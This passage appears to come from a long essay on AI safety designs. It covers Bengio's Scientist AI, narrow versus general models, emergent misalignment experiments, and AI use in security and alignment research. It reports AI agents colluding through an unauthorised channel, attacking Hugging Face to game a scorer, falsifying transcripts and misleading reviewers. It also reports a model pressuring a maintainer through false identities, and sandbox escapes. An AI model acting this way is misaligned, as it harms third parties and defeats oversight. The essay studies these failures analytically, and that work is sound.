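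Bengio and colleagues say that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals. The Scientist AI is intelligent, but it has little ability to affect the world because it can only report probabilities, and its training is supposed to keep it from acquiring goals.

They give several reasons for expecting this to work. Each question has one correct probability according to the world model, so a perfectly trained system could give only that answer. A system that learns only to assign accurate probabilities also has no reason to prefer one outcome to another, unlike a chess program trained to win. The Scientist AI keeps no memory between questions that it could use to carry out a long plan. And it learns to treat "someone wrote that *X* is true" as a different claim from "*X* is true", so it can explain what people write without adopting their aims. Today's language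 models, by contrast, are trained to imitate people and then to win their approval.

A prediction can still change the world, as when a share-price forecast makes a company go bankrupt. Bengio and colleagues propose that the Scientist AI answer as if it didn't exist or its answer had no effect. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from Bengio's research organisation LawZero, calls the corresponding property of the training "consequence invariance", which means the system gets no reward for anything that happens as a result of its answers.

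### Could the predictor be a hidden agent?

The hardest objection is that training might produce an agent anyway. The argument from a single correct answer applies to a perfectly trained system, and Bengio and colleagues accept that real training will only approximate one. A system could answer almost every question honestly and still distort the few answers that mattered most, for example by rating a dangerous plan as safe, and testers might never ask those questions. The danger is greater because a predictor good enough to anticipate a deceptive agent must understand deception very well. Yudkowsky made the same complaint about AI critics.

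Bengio and colleagues reply that a system can model agents without being one, much as a scientist can study a predator's behaviour without hunting. They also argue that more computing power would make the system safer by bringing it closer to the correct probabilities, whereas current systems seem to become more prone to deception as they grow. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio added that predictors with goals make up an exponentially small share of all possible predictors, so training is unlikely to produce one by accident. He conceded that the system might withhold some of its knowledge, but argued that people could trust it when it expressed high confidence.

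LawZero developed this reply into a formal safety case in July 2026. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many answers. Training does not encourage such dishonesty and penalises the inaccurate probabilities it would require. LawZero concludes that, under stated conditions, the chance of training a dangerous predictor is extremely small.

This is a better answer than pointing out that the system cannot act directly in the world. Agents usually acquire unwanted goals because training rewards them for results, and this design removes that reward. Doubt remains about rare and unfamiliar cases, because training can correct a bad probability only where it has relevant evidence, and there is very little evidence about whether a new kind of plan would disempower humanity. The system might express proper uncertainty in such cases, but then the guard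 would block many plans that people need.

LawZero says the argument depends on assumptions and covers only the risk that the predictor itself develops hidden goals, not deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or more capable agents that people build on top of the predictor. The last is a large gap, because anyone can turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal, carrying out the answer and reporting what happened. Bengio and colleagues would use another copy of the Scientist AI to screen such questions, though a copy may well share the original's mistakes. They add that laws and treaties would still be necessary.

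### What LawZero has built

Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) reported that LawZero had 15 researchers and nearly $30 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn. Fortune (2026) reported that by January 2026 Bengio was very confident that people could build AI systems without hidden goals, though he had felt desperate about the problem three years earlier.

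In the short-term version of the research plan, researchers would make a guard by fine-tuning an existing frontier model to generate explanations and estimate risks. This could be ready much sooner than the long-term version, but the guard might inherit habits that the original model learnt from imitating and pleasing people. The long-term version would train a new system from scratch with the objective that supports the safety argument. The July 2026 safety case is a theoretical result for that kind of system, and LawZero proposed experiments to test its assumptions. LawZero also said it was researching extensions that could act as agents, a part of the problem that the safety case does not resolve.

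In this design, the guard has the general intelligence. The agent that does the work can be narrow, but Bengio and colleagues require the guard to be at least as cognitively capable as the agent, since a cleverer agent could find ways around it. A guard for many services would have to understand all their fields and how their actions might combine. Like davidad's design, this one therefore doesn't keep every component weak. It is meant to separate general intelligence from goals.

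Davidad's later proposal and Bengio's both restrict a powerful system to questions with one correct answer, so that it has no room to pursue aims of its own. This suits estimating a risk or checking a design better than inventing a strategy, where there may be thousands of acceptable answers and no agreed way to rank them. People would still need a strategy for a pivotal task. They could devise one themselves and use a trustworthy predictor to identify its dangers. If they asked a more capable planner instead, they would be relying on the predictor, as a guard, to detect a bad plan that they couldn't recognise themselves.

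## Specialised and general models compared by experiment

Davidad's and Bengio's designs both include a component with general intelligence. People could leave that component out if specialised models were good enough for every part of a pivotal task, and if training a model for one job reliably confined its behaviour to that job. Researchers have begun to test both conditions, though on much smaller tasks.

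### Why general models and agents might win

In 2016, Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition would favour AI systems that act for themselves. He based this partly on Amdahl's law, which implies that if people take up a share *h* of a process's time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times faster. For example, if a human reviewer takes 10 per cent of the time, the process can become at most ten times faster.

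Gwern adds that the human may eventually make the results worse. In chess tournaments where people played with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Later, players mainly picked from the computer's suggestions, and from about 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

Gwern's other argument is that agents learn better. An agent can choose which data to study, how long to think about a problem and when to consult an outside source. He also gives a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, because it can choose to only answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough experience to learn when not to act.

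However, a system can act without being general, like a warehouse robot, or answer questions about almost anything without acting, like a language model. Drexler allows services to act within a bounded job, so Gwern's argument is a stronger objection to requiring human approval than to keeping services narrow. As Drexler noted, language models also learned a great deal without acting, so the part of an agent that is expensive to build may itself be a tool.

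The 2023 objection that Drexler had neglected foundation models is a more direct challenge to narrow systems. The critic imagined that automating a job with its own model would cost $1 trillion, while a general model would cost $999 billion to build and another $1 billion to adapt to each job. The two approaches would cost the same for one job, but automating a hundred jobs would cost $100 trillion with separate models and only about $1.1 trillion with a shared one.

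The figures are invented, but they illustrate why developers stopped training a new model for every task. The critic still expected developers to use specialised models, because small models are cheaper to run, but thought they would make them by adapting and compressing general ones. Most services, including the critic models in an open agency, would then be derived from a few models and might share the same faults.

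### The case for specialisation

In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) define a system as general if outsiders can ask it to do many different tasks. By this definition, a huge language model that only recommends videos is specialised. So is a company that sells one product, even though it employs accountants, lawyers and sales staff. This sense of "specialised" is close to the usual meaning of "narrow" in "narrow AI service".

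Specialisation can harm people by making their work repetitive, but there seems to be no reason to worry about boring an algorithm. Business offers another reason to prefer generality, since companies sometimes do better by making everything themselves, especially when contracts with suppliers are hard to write. However, their customers then depend heavily on one firm. For example, the hackers who broke into Microsoft's cloud in 2023 may have endangered all of its customers as well as the American institutions they were targeting.

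The statistical reason is harder to dismiss. Stein's paradox says that if you want to estimate three or more quantities from noisy measurements, you can reduce the total expected error by estimating them together, even if they have nothing to do with one another. For *p* measurements with a variance of 1, one way to do this is to multiply each of them by

1 − (*p* − 2) / (*x₁*² + *x₂*² + … + *xₚ*²).

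If the measurements are 2, 1 and 2, their squares add up to 9, so the multiplier is 1 − 1/9, or 8/9, and the estimates become about 1.78, 0.89 and 1.78. Similarly, a model trained on many fields may have a lower total error than a set of models each trained on a single field.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that this leaves out the extra computation and assumes that all the data are safe to combine. In practice, some data are private and some come from people trying to corrupt the model. The guarantee also applies only to the total, so the estimate of any one quantity can get worse. This matters if people need a particular service to be right.

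They argue for specialised models mainly on security grounds. A model with more parameters gives attackers more room to hide harmful training data, and a model that accepts longer inputs gives them more ways to manipulate it. Engineers can also study a specialised component thoroughly. For example, cryptographers have examined SHA-256, a function that computes a fixed-length fingerprint of a file, for decades, and programmers use it widely because it does one well-defined thing. Specialisation also lets engineers give each component only the access it needs. A video recommender, for instance, doesn't need access to anyone's webcam.

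However, the argument about parameters doesn't match their definition. A language model with a trillion parameters has the same weaknesses whether outsiders can ask it for one task or a thousand. Restricting access makes the whole system safer, but developers would get the other benefits only from models that are smaller or trained on less varied data.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues also appeal to comparative advantage, the economic principle that a less productive worker can still contribute by specialising. This holds because the more productive worker has limited time. Developers can run as many copies of a general model as their chips allow, so a weaker specialist is worth using only where it does the job with less computation, or where its users will pay for greater safety.

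### Making a narrow model

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, investigated when developers can train a narrow model from scratch. They used an artificial puzzle in which a small neural network receives a string of ones and zeros and must determine whether certain positions contain an odd or even number of ones. Four easy versions each used a different set of four positions out of 64, and a hard version used all 16 of those positions. Extra digits indicated which version to solve, but the network had to learn which positions were relevant.

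The researchers trained 40 networks on all five versions, and 27 of them learned the hard version within two billion examples. They trained another 40 on the hard version alone, and none learned it.

A network that has learned the easy versions can combine their answers. If the four sets contain 3, 2, 1 and 4 ones, the answers are odd, even, odd and even, and the total is even because two of them are odd. A network that hasn't learned the easy versions has to find the right 16 positions directly. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions from 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. Finding only 15 of the 16 gives answers no better than a coin toss.

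One possible reason why general models are good at narrow jobs is that some skills may depend on simpler ones that a developer wouldn't think to include in a narrow training set. But Michaud and colleagues say the puzzle in their experiment is contrived, and point out that nobody has to train a self-driving car on a large collection of text. The "broad" training in the experiment was also quite narrow, because it consisted of four pieces of the same problem. Someone who knew which simpler skills a job required could train a model on only those. That might be feasible for protein design, but nobody has a list of the simpler skills behind good political strategy.

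If people can't train a specialist from scratch, they can try to extract one from a general model. Pruning removes parts of the large model and retrains what remains. Distillation trains a new, smaller model to imitate the large one's answers. Michaud and colleagues compared both methods with training from scratch on recognising handwritten even digits. Pruning reached 97 per cent accuracy with less data than the other two, and only pruning reliably reached that accuracy with fewer than 25 neurons in the network's hidden layers.

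They also pruned a billion-parameter language model to specialise in Python code. It needed less data to reach a given level of performance than same-sized models that they trained from scratch or distilled from a larger model. They call this result tentative. The comparison also leaves out the training of the original general model, so it supports the 2023 critic's prediction that developers will make specialists out of general models.

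Pruning may not remove the intended abilities. In networks that had learned to solve two unrelated hard puzzles, the researchers tried to keep one skill and remove the other. A little retraining often brought back some of the removed skill, because the network had spread both skills over the same neurons. The researchers could prevent this by first training the network with a penalty that pushed unneeded connections towards zero. In the language model, however, after retraining, removing parts at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least relevant to Python. The researchers didn't test whether the pruned language model had lost its other abilities, so it may not have become narrower.

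Michaud and colleagues suggest that a narrow model may never be as strong as a general one if the general model's intelligence comes from a single method that it applies to everything. Soares believes that it does. If a general model is instead a large collection of separate skills, people should be able to take out the ones they need. Experiments by Michaud and colleagues give some support to the separate-skills view in small networks, but don't settle which view is true of the largest ones.

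### Contests between specialists and general models

Results from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, show how quickly general models can overtake specialised ones. In 2024, Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on that year's problems. AlphaProof searched for proofs in a formal language, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved geometry problems. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of six problems and scored 35, enough for gold. They worked in ordinary language and within the pupils' time limit.

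The problems were different and the general models benefited from another year of research, so this isn't a controlled comparison. The specialists also weren't entirely separate from general AI, since AlphaProof included a language model trained on broad data. Still, the specialists' advantage in a field with exact rules and checkable answers lasted about a year.

Specialised AI systems can lead their fields, so Michaud and colleagues were too sweeping when they wrote in 2025 that the most competent AI system in any given field was a general one. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, learned from known structures and genetic sequences. GraphCast, a weather forecasting model, learned from decades of weather records. Both became leading systems without learning from general text, which contains very little of the information they need. The knowledge required can also vary within a field.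 In medicine, reading one type of scan depends mostly on images, while treating a patient with several illnesses requires broad knowledge.

Specialised models therefore seem most promising for pivotal tasks that produce their own data, such as monitoring data centres' electricity use or screening orders for synthetic DNA. Negotiating a treaty or planning a defence is much more like the work that general models do well. A hidden fault would also be most dangerous in such jobs, which fits Ngo's worry that safer services would be less competitive.

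### Does narrow training keep behaviour narrow?

If most services are adapted general models, their safety depends partly on what adaptation does to them. Developers usually adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of the job. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws and didn't mention them. Afterwards the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including talk of killing people and taking over the world. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't have this effect.

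Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. It happened in about 20 per cent of answers to eight questions that they had picked because the results were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was only 6 per cent on the 48 questions that Betley's team had chosen in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate, but it is still alarming for a model that learned only to write bad code.

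*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, found the same thing with bad advice. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtle errors, which people checking the data are less likely to notice, had a slightly larger effect than obvious ones.

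The effect also appeared when the researchers rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers without showing it any examples. Some of the resulting models referred in their written reasoning to playing a different character, such as a "bad boy". The researchers searched GPT-4o for patterns of internal activity that became stronger after the harmful fine-tuning. One pattern was usually active when the model processed text quoting morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

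Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of people during its original training. In their account, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character who would give such advice and who also behaves badly in other ways. If this is right, a protein model that has never learned from human conversation should be much less vulnerable to this effect. These experiments can't confirm that, because they all began with language models.

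The researchers created these faults on purpose, but an ordinary service could develop similar faults by accident. Wang and colleagues also trained models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks. These models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, although they weren't broadly malicious and scored zero on the main test of misalignment. An auditor that learned to cheat like this could be worse than no auditor, because people would trust its reports.

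### How often it happens

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open-weight models. They fine-tuned each on secure and insecure code and asked it to complete 240 sentences, one of which began by saying that someone had betrayed the speaker's trust. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the speaker end the friendship when it was trained on secure code, but go after the person with a gun when it was trained on insecure code.

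Another model scored the completions from 0 to 10, with 10 being fully aligned. The researchers compared the average scores of each model's secure-code and insecure-code versions in two runs with different random starting points. The insecure-code version was significantly more misaligned in both runs for only two models, and in one of the two runs for three others.

| Model | Parameters | Points lost after insecure code | Last safe step, out of 40 | Coding task learned by then |
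|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 and 4.42 | 8 and 8 | 93% and 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 and 1.21 | 24 and 12 | 97% and 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 2.29 in one run | 36 | 98.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 2.06 in one run | 28 | 87% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 1.00 in one run | 32 | 100% |

Larger models were generally more vulnerable, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and the severity of the effect. The models usually learned most of the task before they became misaligned, so Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the problem to overtraining. In five of the seven affected runs, developers could have stopped training before the misalignment appeared and kept at least 90 per cent of the skill. Outsiders can't stop GPT-4o's fine-tuning partway, but training it much more slowly removed about three-quarters of the misalignment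 and kept nearly 98 per cent of the skill.

Reckless medical advice was a much harder case. It made all 12 models misaligned, and early stopping could not prevent this in any of them while preserving 90 per cent of task performance. Some of this is unsurprising, because bad medical advice and the test questions both concern harm to people. But *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) also reports that, on 168 prompts unrelated to the subject of the training, models trained on bad medical or sports advice gave misaligned answers 27 per cent of the time, and models trained on bad financial advice 35 per cent.

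The effect doesn't occur in every model, but it isn't limited to the largest ones. Developers would be unwise to assume that a small service is safe because insecure code had little effect on models of that size.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different training schedules to find one that taught a model the narrow behaviour without the broad one. They found no strong run that was better aligned while fitting the training data equally well. This doesn't necessarily contradict the results on early stopping, because a model may perform nearly all of a task before it fits the examples as closely as it can. They also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning helped predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards, so developers might be able to find some of the weak points before they adapt a model.

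None of these experiments tests a pivotal task. The models mostly answered short questions, and giving a malicious answer is very different from pursuing a malicious plan for months. No model made the kind of jump in ability that Soares fears, either. But the results complicate his view that abilities will spread to new situations while good behaviour won't, because bad behaviour spread from one field to many others. If good behaviour spreads as easily, services might be easier to align than he thinks.

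### Can developers repair the damage?

Wang and colleagues found some evidence that narrow fine-tuning can reduce misalignment. After GPT-4o had been trained on insecure code, they fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent. Correct health advice, though unrelated to programming, worked almost as well, reducing them to 0.5 per cent.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, only 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and it didn't return during the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the repaired model again.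 The effect of a superficial difference in the data can therefore look like a change in values, though this result doesn't show that Wang and colleagues made the same mistake.

Rao and colleagues also ran a standard test of whether a model will answer harmful requests. The test barely detected the problem, because the misaligned model responded to harmful questions much as before but gave harmful answers to innocent ones. Someone testing a service would therefore need to ask it ordinary questions, including ones unrelated to its task.

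*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews several repairs that hide some of the bad behaviour instead of removing it. In one study, three methods developers use in practice reduced misalignment, but the remaining misalignment appeared only in response to certain cues, some of them harmless. Early stopping removed the problem from one model but only suppressed it in another. A service could therefore pass its tests and then misbehave when a user's message contained one of these cues.

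Examining a model's internals might reveal misalignment earlier than testing its behaviour. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples, visible misalignment appeared once about 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was bad. The internal pattern linked to toxic characters was already stronger when 5 per cent of the examples were bad, though the models still scored zero for misalignment on the behavioural test. Auditors could therefore check for internal patterns as well as bad answers, if they have access to the model's internals and already know which pattern matters.

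## High-stakes work given to AI systems so far

Laboratory comparisons of narrow and general models have mostly used puzzles and short questions. By late 2026, people had also given AI systems work with real consequences, including software hardening and alignment research, both on the list of candidate pivotal tasks. These cases show whether people chose narrow or general systems and how much of the work they kept for themselves.

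### Protein structures

The clearest success for a narrow service is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. A biologist supplies a protein's amino acid sequence, and the system returns its probable shape, with a confidence estimate for each part. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 won CASP, a contest in which teams predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Many of its predictions were about as accurate as the measurements. By 2022 DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

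AlphaFold predicts only protein structures, so people must still decide which proteins to study, whether to believe a prediction and what to do with it. Its developers had decades of measured structures to train it on and a blind test with known answers, but few parts of a pivotal task have comparable training data or tests.

### Finding flaws in software

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations that maintain important software access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general language model that was unusually good at finding security flaws. The aim was to let defenders find the flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with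 an older Claude model. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, based on Anthropic's survey of some of its partners.

People do most of the work after a flaw is found. They confirm that it is real, judge how serious it is, write a repair and install it. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of its own scans of open-source software, which anyone can inspect and which volunteers often maintain. On 2 November it showed these totals:

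| Stage | Findings | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 37,966 | Claude models |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Outside security firms |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | Outside security firms |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087, including 3,225 without outside review | Anthropic and the firms |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Maintainers |
| Repaired | 629 | Maintainers |

Maintainers had fixed about 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic says that human review limits how many it can report, and in May some maintainers asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

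Even 629 may be too high. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic had added 4,613 findings to the ledger since September but marked only 15 more as fixed. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 of them, 19 of which weren't vulnerabilities. That is one project, but it suggests that the 94 per cent accuracy rate on Anthropic's dashboard, which covers only findings that outside firms reviewed, is a poor guide to the accuracy of the reports maintainers receive.

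Companies that repair their own code have done much better. An October edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in one monthly batch, after fixing nearly 1,000 in September, already about ten times the usual number. Microsoft credited AI for the volume. It employs people with the authority to change its software, whereas a volunteer may receive hundreds of reports from a company that isn't responsible for the repairs.

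This supports the objection to Yudkowsky that much security work needs extra labour rather than superhuman thought, although AI supplied labour only for the search for flaws. Delays in fixing them matter because attackers can use the same models. In November, Hackaday described a serious Linux flaw that an Anthropic researcher had reported. The main Linux developers released a four-line fix in mid-October. On 31 October, two major distributors, Ubuntu and Red Hat, still listed their versions as vulnerable, and a security researcher had already seen somebody scanning the internet for machines to attack.

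OpenAI's own search of Linux, also in October, shows how cheap attacks may become. Its automated system found 2,300 possible flaws and produced 948 working attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of a computer, at about $1,279 each. OpenAI said it was sending the flaws and proposed repairs to Linux developers, starting with the most critical, but an attacker would need only one unrepaired flaw.

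### General models with restricted access

Mythos Preview isn't a narrow system. Anthropic kept it from the public because it thought no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. In October, Anthropic replaced its original access arrangements with three tiers, according to CNA. The lowest is for defensive work such as analysing malicious software, the middle adds authorised attempts to break into systems, and the highest covers tests of power grids, flight systems and bank transfers. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet each member of the highest tier.

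OpenAI has made a similar choice. When it announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the public version refused advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI planned to widen access and relax some safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. The system that searched Linux may be a partial exception, since it used an unreleased model that OpenAI calls "cyber-focused", though a model with that focus can still keep its other abilities.

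Developers have therefore kept the models general and restricted their permissions. This fits Drexler's later view better than his 2019 one. AlphaFold can't be used to break into a bank, whatever its user wants, but with a general model people have to trust the vetting of users, the refusals that developers train into it and the controls around it to keep it safe.

### Automating alignment research

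Researchers have also given general models bounded tasks in alignment research. In early 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents had outperformed human researchers on one open problem, training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) then tried ten problems, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

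For each problem, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a small model so that it failed less often. Each agent read earlier research and wrote a description of its proposed method before seeing any results. It then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the outcome. The agents read one another's results before trying again, and repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

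The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that improved from 60 to 80 out of 100 would therefore score 0.5. The researchers combined the tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root. If a method scored 0.5 on two tests and 0 on a third, the ordinary average would be 0.33 but the geometric mean would be 0, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving on the easy tests and neglecting a hard one.

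The best methods reduced all ten failures, and they also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, but a method that passed could still have damaged abilities they didn't measure.

Twenty-eight human researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety, also proposed methods for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic says the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, and the humans 20 per cent. But each researcher had at most eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing how it performed. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it also benefited from luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct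 comparison. They see it as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

In a separate trial, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 retrain an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the retrained model scored 65 per cent on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. This is encouraging evidence that weaker systems can help align stronger ones, but the gap in ability between the two models was small and the audit covered only known failures.

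The researchers caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of those agents resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, but eight tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their methods. None of the methods in the final results came from cheating. However, the reviewer and the system that confirmed the cheating were also built on Opus 4.8, so they may have missed tricks that the model is bad at recognising. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

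Agents have no test to practise on for a sharp left turn, which is Soares's central worry. Chen and colleagues recognise that, more generally, agents have nothing to improve against when a failure is new or too rare to measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic, arguing in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that when people select AI research for seeming correct, the remaining mistakes will be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Copies of a model may also repeat the same mistake, which could look like independent confirmation. The experiment therefore supports using bounded services for the measurable part of alignment research, but people would still have to do the part that a pivotal task would probably depend on.

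### Do people keep their part when speed pays?

Ngo expected competition to push people out of decisions, while Shah expected people to hand over tactical choices and keep the strategic ones. One relevant figure comes from Anthropic, which said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision. That figure was for August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The measure is Anthropic's own, and the company used its own models to make the ratings.

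The figure measures who leads pieces of work, not who chooses the company's goals, so Shah could still be right. But the change took only six months, and Amdahl's law gives a reason to expect more change. If the 26 per cent were a share of working time and Claude's part took no time, the other 74 per cent would still limit research to about 1.35 times its original speed. A company that wanted to go much faster would have to hand over more of the remaining work, including the supervision.

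In software security, outside review of reported flaws was the slow step, and Anthropic sent many reports to maintainers without it. It had sent 1,129 this way by May and 3,225 by November, or 63 per cent of all its reports by then. Some maintainers had asked for unreviewed reports, and people still decided whether to accept each repair. But one human check had become optional, and maintainers who were already overloaded had to sort real flaws from false ones.

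Chen and colleagues found another reason for people to stop directing AI agents. They started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own in another 30. The two groups performed about equally well. If human direction costs money and adds nothing measurable, people will stay involved only out of concern about what the tests don't measure.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each with one bounded task, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents nonetheless exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined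 an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

The agents were mostly stuck. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of the tasks were impossible. The agents looked for a general way to cheat the automatic scorer, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The attack didn't raise their scores, because OpenAI hadn't included the check they were trying to get around.

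The agents also organised themselves. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and nine of the 30 agents that METR sampled at random had received work that traced back to it. Some risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the group. Together they achieved things that none could have achieved alone, much as Tomašev and colleagues had warned.

Like services, these agents had a bounded task, though the models behind them were general. The limits on the task did not limit what the agents did to complete it. A short-term goal that they couldn't reach by permitted means was enough to lead them to use other means, even without a lasting goal of their own.

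The incident isn't a fair test of Drexler's conditions for preventing collusion, since many of the agents were copies of the same model, shared a channel and could build on a lasting record. But OpenAI thought it had met one of those conditions, restricted communication. Any resource that several systems can reach may connect them, even if they were designed to be separate. The people in charge of an open agency would have to keep trying to break its barriers themselves, and stop the work when they succeeded.

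Disagreement among the agents gave little protection. Some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. One noted that it shouldn't harm a real company's systems, then continued after another agent told it to go ahead. A refusal can protect people only if it stops the project or reaches somebody who can stop it, and these agents could do neither.

Human oversight also failed. An OpenAI team had noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know what the agents had been doing. OpenAI had monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but didn't run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, though OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight. In a later test,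 the instructions and software around its public products made the model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure, which suggests that ordinary precautions can greatly reduce the risk if people apply them everywhere.

Auditors had trouble with the evidence too. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI limited the outside review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though METR said this left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise.

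The attack also exposed a weakness in restricted access. When Hugging Face tried to investigate with commercial AI models, safeguards blocked the models from processing the attackers' methods. Thomas Wolf, one of the company's founders, explained in ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* that it had to use an open-weight model instead. Alexander Martin of The Record reported that OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models without the restrictive filters. A defender who hasn't already been approved for access may need help within hours, so a government that relied on AI services for protection would have to approve many organisations before an attack began.

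Later disclosures made it harder to treat what happened in July as a single company's mistake. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes a test that the UK AI Security Institute ran in the summer on Mythos 5, a successor to the model Anthropic first gave defenders. The model's task was to retrieve data from a simulated network. It created false identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code, and it was very difficult to redirect even after Anthropic told it that it was dealing with real people.

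Anthropic said in October that its newer models were less likely to do such things. In November it released Mythos 5.2, which it says is better at finding flaws and tries less often to escape from controlled tests (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). If outside testers confirm both claims, that would show that developers can make a model both more useful to defenders and easier to contain. Developers would still have to show that the improvement holds when hundreds of copies face a task they cannot complete.

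## Whether others can be kept from building a general agent

Even if one developer learns to contain its own systems, others could still build a general agent. Soares raised this problem in his second answer to Drexler. In Soares's paraphrase, Drexler hoped that siloed components could share a language expressive enough to help people but not enough to make the components dangerous. Soares replied that undivided systems would snowball in ability and end the world first.

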